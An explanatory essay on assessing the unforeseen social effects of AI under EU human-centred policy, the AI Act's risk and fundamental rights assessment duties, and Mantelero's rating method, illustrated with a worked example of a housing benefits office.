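# Assessing the unforeseen social effects of AI under human-centred, safety-first rules

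## What human-centred, safety-first AI means and which methods were found missing

Assessing the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out how a system affects the people who use it, the organisations that run it and everyone else, which is different from testing whether it performs its task correctly. European Union institutions have made a political promise that AI will be human-centred (their own texts often say "human-centric"), meaning that people's needs, rights and control should guide how developers design it and how authorities govern it. Their approach is also safety-first, meaning that preventing harm takes priority over other aims when they conflict. Borsci, Lehtola and colleagues (2022) argued in *Embedding artificial intelligence in society* that the methods for keeping this promise were missing, and that AI could therefore spread through European societies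 with unforeseen effects.

A case from Chicago illustrates such effects. The police there used software that generated "heat maps" of the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. The researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo discussed the maps in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a 2016 comment in *Nature*. A study had just found that the maps made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. An engineer testing such software would compare its scores with later shootings to check whether high-scoring people were involved more often than others. The software could pass that test and the study's findings would still stand, because they concern what officers did with the maps, which nobody can learn by examining the software.

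### What the EU promised

Two documents set out the promise. Neither is a law, unlike the AI Act, which came later. The older is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission published the guidelines, but an independent group of 52 experts from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations wrote them. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, described the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The experts started from the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter and drew four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can learn what a system does and why. They derived seven requirements from the principles, and then a list of questions from the requirements that developers can ask themselves.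 The table gives the requirements and the principle that Borsci and colleagues saw behind each.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Main principle behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and keep oversight of the system | Autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reproducible results | Prevention of harm |
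| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, sound data, legitimate access to it | Prevention of harm |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, users who know they are dealing with an AI | Explicability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, a say for those concerned | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, attention to effects on society and democracy | Prevention of harm, fairness |
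| Accountability | Audits, reports of negative effects, redress | Fairness |

A year later, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for legislation. The Commission strongly supported a human-centric approach, repeated the seven requirements, and asked for attention to the effects of AI on society as a whole as well as on individuals. It proposed a narrower focus for the rules themselves, writing that a regulatory framework "should concentrate on how to minimise the various risks of potential ...".

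Borsci and colleagues argued that harm prevention had taken priority over the other three principles, although the four are officially equal. Their first piece of evidence is the count in the table, where harm prevention and fairness each underlie three requirements, while autonomy and explicability underlie one each. Their second is that the expert group offered "no fixed solutions" for conflicts between principles. Developers therefore have to look elsewhere for guidance, and the White Paper's sentence about minimising harm favours harm prevention.

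The count is weak evidence. It would rank fairness equal to harm prevention, and the number of requirements under a principle does not measure its weight. The White Paper is better evidence, but parts of it count against the idea that two principles were neglected. The European Commission included loss of privacy, limits on free expression and damage to human dignity among the harms, so it covered much of what a philosopher would class as autonomy. After more than 350 organisations had tried out the experts' questions, it also noted that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight, which are requirements under the two supposedly neglected principles. As Smuha pointed out, the experts also held some rights to be absolute, and wrote that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form.

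The part of the argument that holds up concerns what assessors look for. An assessor who treats loss of autonomy as one more harm to avoid will look for damage, such as leaked records or a wrongly refused loan. But when someone gradually stops making up her own mind because the system's suggestions are usually good, there is no incident to log.

### The quarrel over "human-centred"

Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, criticises the idea of human-centred AI. The paper examines 20 academic texts on the subject using the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who saw "the human" as a recent invention of European thought that might well disappear again.

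Ryan's bluntest charge is that advocates of human-centred AI define it against a straw man. They contrast it with "machine-centred" AI, yet nobody seems to describe their own work that way, and people build AI for people. The advocates may only mean that AI development is not human-centred *enough*, but then they have to rank some values as more human than others, which would require a fixed idea of human nature. Ryan thinks that no such idea is available, and that past attempts at one have served to declare whole groups less than human. He also finds it contradictory that advocates trace biased AI to human data, designers and users, and then prescribe more human involvement as the usual remedy. Finally, he argues that adopting the label requires so little that a large company can do it and look ethical without ever showing what it did, which he calls "human-washing".

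Defenders can answer most of these objections. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, says that AI should strengthen what people can do instead of replacing them, and that people should keep the leading role and the final decision. An outsider can check whether a developer has built a system that way, so the term means something even if no machine-centred school exists. The objection about human nature does not apply to the EU version, because the expert group built on a list of rights that European governments had already agreed. On bias, the people who oversee a system need not be the ones who cause its bias, though whether they catch it has to be measured. Ryan himself concedes that Foucault's book offers little clear guidance on what to do instead.

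Human-washing is harder to answer because neither Xu's definition nor the seven requirements can stop a company from using the word "human-centred". Only a test that the company might fail would make the label meaningful. A society-centred label, which some critics prefer, would need the same kind of test.

### Where the methods ran out

The lack of such tests was an old complaint. After four workshops on AI in 2016, which contributed to a White House report, Crawford and Calo wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI and that there were "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" on human populations.

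Crawford and Calo reviewed three existing approaches and found them valuable but insufficient, even together. In the first, companies deployed a system and then complied with whatever rule or outcry followed, as Google did in 2015 when it adjusted its image recognition software after it had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. In the second, designers ran focus groups and built the values of future users into the product, which is useful but assumes that there will be a product. In the third, commentators debated whom a driverless car should hit in an emergency, which is little help in deciding how safe the car should be before it goes on the road. Crawford and Calo called for a "social-systems analysis", in which researchers think through all the possible effects of a system on all parties, from its conception to its regulation. For the Chicago maps, researchers would study the history of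 the police data, ask residents how the police treat their neighbourhood, and weigh the data against the answers. They would also ask whether the police use similar techniques to find officers who are likely to commit misconduct.

These are good questions, but they are not yet a method. "All the possible effects on all parties" is an endless list, and two teams that tried to write it could produce different lists and have no way to tell which was better.

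Borsci and colleagues located the gap more precisely using a model from social psychology, the culture cycle of Hamedani and Markus, which describes a culture as four elements that act on one another. *Ideas* are the values people hold. *Institutions* give those ideas official form in laws and guidelines. *Interactions* are the practices through which people carry the ideas out, and *individuals* are the people who live with them. Change can begin with individuals and work up into law. It can also begin at the top, as EU policy on AI does, and work down to individuals, who may start a countermovement if they dislike it.

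The authors found two stages of the cycle complete: the ideas, in the form of European values, and the institutions. The first gap was at interactions, meaning the practical work of designing and assessing AI. The EU had supplied a high-level list of criteria for this work and left the market to discover how to meet them. At the level of individuals, it had described threats to human rights but had given no clear picture of the benefits and threats that people and states would have to weigh in daily life. The authors feared that each member state would fill this gap for itself. They compared the danger to the euro crisis, which they attributed to a failure of regulation, but admitted that the comparison was speculative.

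The expert group recognised part of the problem. Its guidelines said that for AI "traditional testing is not enough", but they said little about what should replace it, only that different methods might complement or replace one another. Smuha's account helps explain why. The group had wanted to try out its assessment list on a few real uses of AI before publishing, but the nine-month deadline left no time. Outside organisations tried the list after publication, and in July 2020 the group presented a revised version, a self-assessment checklist called ALTAI.

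Borsci and colleagues warned that, without new measures of how people and AI interact, developers could use the available methods to find shortcuts and tick off the trustworthiness criteria instead of rigorously stress-testing their systems. For example, a bank asked about human oversight might truthfully name the loan officer who signs every decision, without showing whether that officer ever disagrees with the system.

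The evidence for all this is uneven. The paper gives no example of a developer who had taken such a shortcut. Its claim that assessors lack a common framework relies on a 2020 review by Federici and colleagues, which covered only how researchers assess the quality of chatbots for people with disabilities or special needs. The paper also lists several recent proposals for designing and testing AI with users, including a guidebook from Google, but complains that no consensus had formed. The paper is right that the EU documents left the methods open, as anyone can confirm by reading them, but it does not establish the much bigger claim that adequate methods existed nowhere.

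Borsci and colleagues proposed that an assessment should cover three things. The first is technical quality. Experts review accuracy, reliability, safety and accessibility, and try to account for possible effects on society by looking at which functions the designers gave to the AI and which to people. The second is co-action, the joint work of person and system. Assessors watch users at work to learn whether the two exchange information well enough to reach the goal safely. The third is human experience, which covers how people see the AI, how they learn to use it and change their behaviour around it, and whether their trust stays in line with what the system deserves over time. They argued that short laboratory studies cannot show this last part, and called for long studies in daily life. Their proposal is a research programme that they did not test on any system. Beyond pointing to existing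 usability standards, they gave assessors no procedure to follow or threshold to apply.

### Co-action and the four levels of assessment

A person and an AI system co-act when they work on a task so that each one's actions depend on the other's. The paper's example is a robot that has to pick up a hose. The robot can determine where to stand, but it cannot account for obstacles. A person can direct it to a better position, but needs information from the robot to know where that is. Suppose a tester finds that the robot positions itself correctly every time on an empty floor and, in a separate exercise, that the operator spots every obstacle. The tester still doesn't know whether the pair will get the hose, because they will fail if the robot's information arrives late or in a form that the operator misreads.

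The same holds for AI without a robot. Borsci and colleagues cited research on AI for medical diagnosis that warned of clinicians passively following the system's indications. An accurate system and a competent doctor can then perform worse together than their separate scores suggest, because the doctor is no longer using that competence. For reasons like this, Borsci and colleagues wanted designers to focus on the exchange between person and AI instead of the human alone, and they told regulators to go beyond the human-centred approach. Xu is warier. He reports the concern that treating people and AI as a team may lead to systems that people can't control, and he accepts collaboration only where people keep the final authority. The two positions also differ on who is responsible for mistakes. Borsci and colleagues would have users and designers share responsibility for the results of the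 exchange, which makes it easy for each to blame the other.

Their list of three is also incomplete. It treats effects on society mainly as something that technical reviewers should bear in mind, and it hardly mentions the organisations that use AI. Yet organisations can cause the problem, as another example from Crawford and Calo shows. A machine-learning technique for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia worked well in most situations, but its output implied that doctors should send patients with asthma home, although such patients are at high risk. Because the hospital automatically sent people with asthma to intensive care, they rarely appeared in the training records as patients who needed further care, and the technique learned to class them as safe. A hospital routine had caused the error, so more tests on the same hospital's records would only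 have reproduced it.

It helps, then, to separate four levels at which an assessor can ask questions. The table applies them to the Chicago maps.

| Level | What the assessor examines | A question about the Chicago maps |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The system by itself | Do high scores go with later shootings? |
| Person with AI | A user and the system at work together | What does an officer do on meeting someone with a high score? |
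| Organisation | The routines, incentives and records of the body that uses the system | Do extra patrols produce extra records, which then raise the same people's scores? |
| Society | People and institutions outside that body | Does crime fall, and which neighbourhoods get the additional policing? |

A good answer in one row doesn't show that the answer in the next will be good. Officers may use the maps carefully while the department's records form a feedback loop, and the crime rate may stay the same even if the department's routines are excellent.

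### Unforeseen effects and the problem of timing

An unforeseen effect is one that nobody listed before release, even if someone could have foreseen it. A nurse at the pneumonia hospital, for example, could probably have predicted the error about asthma if anyone had asked her where asthma patients went on arrival. An effect is unforeseeable only if no reasonable search would have found it. The European Commission's White Paper describes a possible case, in which a system keeps learning while in operation, so that its outcome "could not have been prevented or anticipated at the design phase". The risk in this case comes from patterns that the system later finds in its data.

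Whether an unforeseen effect was foreseeable matters for both blame and method. The expert group asked developers to guard against foreseeable risks, so a developer who calls an effect "unforeseen" has not shown that it fell outside that duty. Developers need a better search for effects that one would have found, and somebody has to watch the system after release for effects that no search would have found.

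Watching has a drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*, 2025). Early on, a developer can redesign a product in a week, but hardly anyone has used it, so there is little evidence to learn from. Once evidence is plentiful, organisations have signed contracts, trained their staff and perhaps closed the office that used to do the job. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only when the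 systems were already in wide use.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He wanted governance that adapts as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two ways to address the dilemma. Regulators can keep their rules flexible and revise them as they learn what a technology does. Researchers can also try to predict, as early as possible, the different futures that a technology may bring, including those that might follow from regulating it. Flexible rules make late changes easier, but only if someone has been measuring effects all along. Even then, a hospital takes far longer to change an established habit than a regulator takes to amend a rule. Early predictions provide information sooner but are often wrong.

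Borsci and colleagues also cited Collingridge. They accepted that no one can predict the full impact of AI before it is widely adopted, but proposed that policymakers anticipate the next turn of the culture cycle. In Chicago, that could have meant asking, before any officer received a map, how the police department would notice if the maps changed whom officers stopped without changing the number of shootings.

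## What EU law requires and how a fundamental rights assessment is done

The 2019 guidelines were voluntary. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, made part of their content legally binding, including duties to look for harm before it happens. The Act divides these duties between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use the systems in their work. Most of the duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing, asylum and public benefits. Separate duties apply to providers of *general-purpose* models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can use for many different tasks.

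### What providers and deployers must foresee

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from misuse that a provider could reasonably expect. The standard is what a careful provider should have anticipated, so a provider in the pneumonia case would today struggle to defend an error that a nurse could probably have predicted.

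Article 9(3) narrows the duty considerably, to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) discusses this limit. If a benefits office tells its caseworkers to close forty files a day, for example, they may stop reading the files that the software has cleared. The harm is foreseeable, but it comes from the office's target, and the provider can do little about it beyond putting a warning in the instructions.

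Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must identify the "specific risks of harm" to the people and groups their use is likely to affect.

Article 3(65) has the widest wording. It defines *systemic risk* to include reasonably foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole", and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce such risks. However, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of those models. A simple scoring program that three hundred towns buy could therefore change how a country distributes welfare without counting as a systemic risk.

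| Duty | Who must look ahead | What they must look for | Examples of social effects outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety and rights that design or information can reduce | Harm from a deployer's targets; slow loss of skill among its staff |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Harm to identifiable groups from this deployer's use | The combined effect of many deployers; hiring by private firms |
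| Article 55, using the definition in Article 3(65) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale harm that arises from those models' capabilities | Effects of smaller models and of specialised systems |

Some effects fall outside all three. For example, a companion app that runs on a small model might take up several hours of a lonely user's day. Such an app would normally be neither high-risk nor a source of systemic risk, and its users are private individuals with no duty to carry out an assessment.

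A code of practice details the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, the European Commission published it in July 2025, and providers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign the code must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. The code's examples include damage to democratic processes and public mental health.

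The two lists impose different duties. A signatory has to study manipulation whether or not it expects a problem, but it has to study an effect on, say, public mental health only if its own search has first identified that effect as a systemic risk. A poor search can therefore leave such an effect unstudied. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 also requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must give the people in charge enough staff, money, information and computing power, but they can do all this without measuring how their models affect society.

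These duties are already enforceable. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises such models, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The new timetable and the draft form

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gave deployers more time by postponing the high-risk duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Among other reasons, the legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and procedures, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

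That explanation gives some support to Borsci and colleagues' complaint that the EU had settled its values and institutions before it had practical methods. The support is limited because slow committees can delay standards, and a finished standard for record-keeping, for example, would not provide a method for detecting social effects.

The same law rewrote two paragraphs of Article 27, both reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many deployers already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Article 27(4) originally made the rights assessment a complement to the data protection assessment. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. Under Article 27(5), the AI Office must produce a questionnaire, which must now allow for this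 where relevant.

The change saves an office from describing the same database twice, but it also makes it easier to carry over a weakness from the data protection assessment. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for researchers applying for EU money, proposes a separate method for rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that, according to the note, data protection assessments should already consider other rights but in practice give them limited attention. An office that pastes in its old assessment may therefore explain thoroughly how long it stores bank statements but say very little about who loses a benefit.

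The European Commission announced a draft of the questionnaire on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Its questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers who must complete the form, when, and how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's. The draft is open for public comment until 15 January 2027. A call for deployers willing to try the form on one of their own systems closed on 4 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how well it works. Once the AI Office finishes the form, deployers will have to use it, probably through an online tool.

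### Who must assess, and what the form must contain

Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone who uses high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure and ordinary private companies that screen job applicants with AI are exempt, even though the Act classes such screening software as high-risk. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, reports that civil rights organisations and other experts object to this limited scope.

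The duty also doesn't apply if the provider decides that its system isn't high-risk, though the provider must register that decision. Article 6(3) allows this for systems on the sensitive list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only "a narrow procedural task". FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a preparatory task can still influence a decision. If software helps to determine an asylum seeker's country of origin from their speech, and nobody corrects its mistake, the person may lose protection.

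A deployer that does have to assess must record six things:

1. the process in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

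The list specifies what goes into the document but not how to judge the size of a risk, which Mantelero's method covers. He describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the May 2026 note is not official guidance, and it addresses research projects, not benefits offices or banks. It is also a little dated. According to Rijo, the websites it cites were last accessed in early 2024, and it does not mention the 2026 amendments. Deployers can borrow the method, but an authority may not accept it.

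For each right, the assessor makes four judgements on a scale of four levels. Mantelero defines the levels in words, roughly as follows.

| Judgement | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability: will the harm occur? | Improbable | Possible | Probable | Highly likely |
| Exposure: how much of the affected population could it reach? | Few people | Some | Most | Almost all |
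| Gravity: how bad would it be? | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Possibly irreversible |
| Effort: how hard would it be to overcome? | Easy | Some difficulty | Serious difficulty | Perhaps impossible |

Probability and exposure give the *likelihood* of harm, and gravity and effort give its *severity*. The assessor reads each result from a four-by-four table, then combines likelihood and severity in another table to get the level of risk for the right being assessed. The assessor does not average the results across rights, because a low risk to someone's privacy does not offset a high risk of discrimination, and an average would obscure the high risk.

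### A benefits office from start to finish

Welfare benefits are a sensible area in which to try out this assessment. CECU discusses SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The office and figures in the following example are invented.

A housing benefits office receives 20,000 applications a year. It wants to buy software to flag applications that may be wrong, so caseworkers can ask for more documents. The office must do a fundamental rights assessment because it is a public body and the Act lists eligibility for public benefits as a sensitive use.

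The first step is *scoping*, in which the office describes the process that uses the software. The description has to follow an application until payment, because a flagged applicant waits six more weeks for the money. Writing only "software flags applications for review" would leave out this delay and make the process sound harmless. The office should also state that the software will run every working day for a three-year contract.

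Next the office lists the people affected. These are the applicants, the children who live with them, and the caseworkers, whose jobs will change. The office suspects that applicants with foreign documents may do worse, because the software treats missing or unusual records as a warning sign.

The office therefore runs the software on last year's applications, for which it already knows the correct answers. The software flags 1,700 of the 2,000 ineligible applications (85%) and wrongly flags 900 of the 18,000 eligible ones (5%). The office then splits the false alarms by group, because these overall rates would not show a difference between groups. The software wrongly flags 450 of the 4,000 eligible applicants with foreign documents (11%), compared with 450 of the other 14,000 eligible applicants (3%).

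The office can now rate the risks. Here it combines any two ratings by taking the level halfway between them and rounding up, so that readers can follow the arithmetic. For example, "very high" and "medium" give "high". Mantelero's tables may differ from this rule in some cells. The last column shows the risk after the measures described below.

| Right, and the harm to it | Probability and exposure | Gravity and effort | Risk at first | Risk after measures |
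|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination: more wrong delays for people with foreign documents | Very high, medium: likelihood high | High, medium: severity high | High | High |
| Social assistance: eligible people go six weeks without money | Very high, low: likelihood high | High, high: severity high | High | Low |
| Effective remedy: people don't know that software flagged them, so can't object | High, very high: likelihood very high | Medium, medium: severity medium | High | Medium |
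| Data protection: staff see more of a file than they need | Low, low: likelihood low | Medium, low: severity medium | Medium | Medium |

The office takes three *mitigation* measures. It pays flagged applicants provisionally while it checks their files, which removes most of the harm from delay. It writes to each of them to explain that software selected the application and how to object. It also has the provider reduce the weight the software gives to missing records. In a new test, the software wrongly flags 240 of the 4,000 eligible people with foreign documents, or 6%, compared with 3% of the others.

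That is a real improvement, but a person with foreign documents is still about twice as likely to face a wrong check. The harm remains very likely and still affects some of the group, so its likelihood is still "high". Its severity has fallen to "medium" because nobody loses money during the check, but the combined risk is still high. If the office scored the levels from one to four and averaged the scores for its four rights, it would get exactly two, a medium risk, and might go ahead, but under Mantelero's rule it still has an unsolved problem with discrimination.

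The office has no good reason to lower the rating on the grounds that a caseworker reviews every flag until it has measured how often caseworkers overrule wrong ones. It has no figures on this yet, and if caseworkers usually go along with the software, their review changes little. The form requires a description of human oversight whether or not the office lowers the rating.

The sensible decision is to postpone the launch and compare the software with a simpler alternative, such as checking a random sample of applications. Article 27 does not require this, and it sets no level of risk above which use must stop. The GDPR is stricter, because an organisation that finds a high risk to people's data and cannot reduce it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Discrimination law still applies to the benefits office, but a claimant may have to bring a case. *A Guide to Fundamental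 Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out five phases for the assessment and says it must inform the decision whether to deploy at all.

If the office launches, it must *notify* the results to the national market surveillance authority, the body that supervises AI products, by submitting the completed form. It must *revise* the form when it considers that any of the information has changed or is out of date. The provisional payments would soon give it a reason to do so, because they protect one group of applicants but could leave another in debt. The 1,700 ineligible applicants whom the software flags would each receive up to six weeks of money they may have to repay, and some of them will have made honest mistakes. Separate duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents may reveal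 further effects after release.

Article 27(2) also allows a deployer to rely on an earlier assessment in a similar case. A neighbouring town with the same software could fairly reuse the office's form if its applicants and routines are similar. But if the town makes no provisional payments, most of the reasoning behind the low rating for social assistance no longer applies.

### Other procedures an assessor may meet

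The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), with Mantelero's help, developed a model similar to the method above. It now offers a free desktop program that applies the model and rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). According to APDCAT, a network of Catalan data protection officers tested the model in five real cases, which is more practical experience than most such methods have. APDCAT (2025) concluded that an assessment needs a team with knowledge of AI, rights and risk management. It also reported that the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities had adopted the model.

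A fundamental rights assessment takes some effort. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, the network's joint form for data protection and fundamental rights, runs to 64 pages. Mantelero told APDCAT in an interview that very few people have the right expertise, and that the data protection officer is the most suitable candidate after some training. This is practical, since many organisations already have one. But if data protection assessments have tended to neglect other rights, giving the new job to the people who wrote them could continue the habit, so the training would have to address this directly.

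The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted its non-binding HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first examine the context to identify risks and decide whether the system needs closer study. They then consult the people concerned, assess the impacts and plan mitigation, and repeat the work as circumstances change. HUDERIA is therefore broader than Article 27, which requires no consultation and starts from the groups affected by one deployer's use of a system. An assessor in the benefits office could use HUDERIA to ask whether citizens and courts can still check how the state makes its decisions.

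ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard that gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals, groups and societies. It helps an organisation decide when to assess, whom to involve, how to record the results and how to fit the work into its existing management. It covers benefits as well as harms, and foreseeable uses beyond the intended one. The guidance is voluntary and does not replace the Article 27 form. A company that operates in many countries may prefer it because it isn't built around the EU's list of rights.

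All of these procedures require judgement about how serious an effect is. They differ mainly in which effects they bring to the assessor's attention. An office that completes the Article 27 form could take its consultation step from HUDERIA and its rating scales from Mantelero.

### What organisations were doing before the duty applied

In December 2025, FRA published the best available evidence on practice. Its researchers conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts on AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. They chose systems from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They also heard from 18 members of the public.

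None of the providers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some tested for bias. They knew little about other rights, even those relevant to their own fields. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment the freedom to choose an occupation, and nobody in policing the presumption of innocence.

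People told the researchers that they relied heavily on human oversight to reduce the risks. FRA was sceptical, because people tend to trust a system's output too much and have biases of their own. It also found few measures backed by evidence that they work. For example, an office that wants to know whether a letter to applicants helps them to object will have trouble finding an answer.

The study is small, and FRA did not claim that the members of the public were representative. The interviews show how much most of these organisations would have to improve. They don't show that organisations broke the law or that the new form will fail, because they took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before Article 27 applied and before any official form existed. Awareness of discrimination had risen since FRA's 2020 research, but FRA noted that this had not necessarily led to better assessments.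 Several interviewees hoped that the Act would help them build better systems, and some asked for templates.

### Where the ratings get their evidence

The benefits office had unusually good evidence because it tested the software on old applications with known outcomes and counted the errors for each group. Article 27 does not require such a test, so an office could submit a complete form without one. It could use the provider's figure of 5% false alarms, which may come from another country with different applicants, and rate the risk of discrimination as low because the provider's documents don't mention any.

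Evidence about severity is harder to get. A manager may see six weeks without housing benefit as a nuisance, while a claimant with no savings knows it could mean eviction. Talking to claimants is an obvious remedy. In a statement on the assessments, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions called for meaningful engagement with those concerned throughout the process (ENNHRI, 2025). It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or to get help from someone who does.

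Before an office starts using an AI system, nobody can have seen how its caseworkers behave after a year of working with it. An assessor can look at similar systems elsewhere or run a pilot, but an honest rating may still have to include "unknown", and a four-level scale has no such level. Assessors may then be tempted to rate anything unstudied as "medium". They should record the evidence beside every rating, so that a reader can distinguish a tested "medium" from a guess.

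### Would two assessors agree?

Two assessors might reach different results from the same evidence. For the risk of discrimination after mitigation, the office rated the probability as very high and the exposure as medium, because it counted the 6% of the group affected as "some" people. A second assessor might rate the probability as high and regard 6% as "few". Under the same combination rule, the likelihood would fall from high to medium and, with the severity unchanged, so would the final risk. One town would launch the software and the other would not, because their assessors chose slightly different words to describe the same probability and exposure.

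A full assessment of four rights, with four judgements on each, requires sixteen ratings, so two assessors have many chances to differ. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each rating, independently of the others, they would complete identical forms only about 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16). Their final risk levels would agree more often, because the tables assign the same level to many different sets of ratings. The assessors may also list different harms in the first place, a bigger source of disagreement that this calculation leaves out.

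FRA found a similar problem at an earlier step, when systems are classified under the Act. In some cases, people who worked on the same system disagreed about its classification, which can determine whether an assessment is done at all. They may have disagreed because their backgrounds and knowledge of the law differed.

Assessors can disagree about "medium" just as much as about a number, though Mantelero is right that a score of 2.3 would suggest a precision that nobody has. Fixed thresholds would help. If an authority defined "few" as less than 5% of the group, two assessors would at least disagree about something they could count. The drawbacks are that 4.9% and 5.1% would get different ratings, and that providers would aim for the lower one.

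The Catalan trials show that teams can apply the model to real systems. To find out whether the ratings are reliable, researchers would have to give the same system and documents to several teams working independently and compare their results. The AI Office could add this test to its own trial of the draft form with little extra effort, by asking two teams at each volunteer organisation to complete the form separately.

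### Effects that a right-by-right form can miss

Assessors miss some effects because they compare people by only one characteristic at a time. Suppose the 4,000 eligible applicants with foreign documents include 2,000 women and 2,000 men, and that after the correction the software wrongly flags 180 of the women and 60 of the men. The rate is 9% for the women and 3% for the men, the same as for applicants without foreign documents. An office that compared only applicants with and without foreign documents would see a 6% rate for those with them and look for a solution for that whole group. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, consider such overlapping disadvantages in judging whether the assessment model is adequate. They also argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

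A longer list of rights and narrower groups would fix some of this, but other effects are hard to tie to any one person's rights. The caseworkers may slowly lose the ability to judge a difficult file because the software has usually sorted it already. Claimants may come to see the office as a fraud investigator. Each effect could be described under some right, such as fair working conditions or social assistance, but the harm to any one person on any one day is close to nothing, so an assessor will reasonably rate its gravity as low.

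People who never appear in the records are a particular problem. If people hear that the office checks foreigners more often, some who are eligible won't apply. If one in ten of the 4,000 stays away, the software wrongly flags fewer people because there are 400 fewer it might have flagged, and the office's figures improve. The form has a place for those who stay away, because the office's use of the software has affected them, but the assessor would have to think of them without seeing them in the data.

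Each deployer also has to assess only its own use of a system. If a hundred offices buy the same software, each one assesses the risk to its own applicants, and each may correctly find that it is modest. A family that moves to another town to escape a wrong flag would then be assessed by the same software again. No deployer has to combine the offices' findings, although the authorities that receive them could. ENNHRI recommended that the assessments address collective and society-wide harm, which would at least make deployers consider it, but a single office doesn't have the data to assess such harm.

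### What the form is good for

A defender of the procedure can accept most of this and still want the form. Article 27 requires an office to answer some questions that, according to FRA's evidence, organisations have not been asking systematically. The office has to name the people who may be harmed, describe what a human reviewer will do, and set up a way to complain, all before the first use, when changes are still easy to make. In the pneumonia case, a form that required the hospital to describe its process from a patient's arrival onward might well have brought out what the nurse knew.

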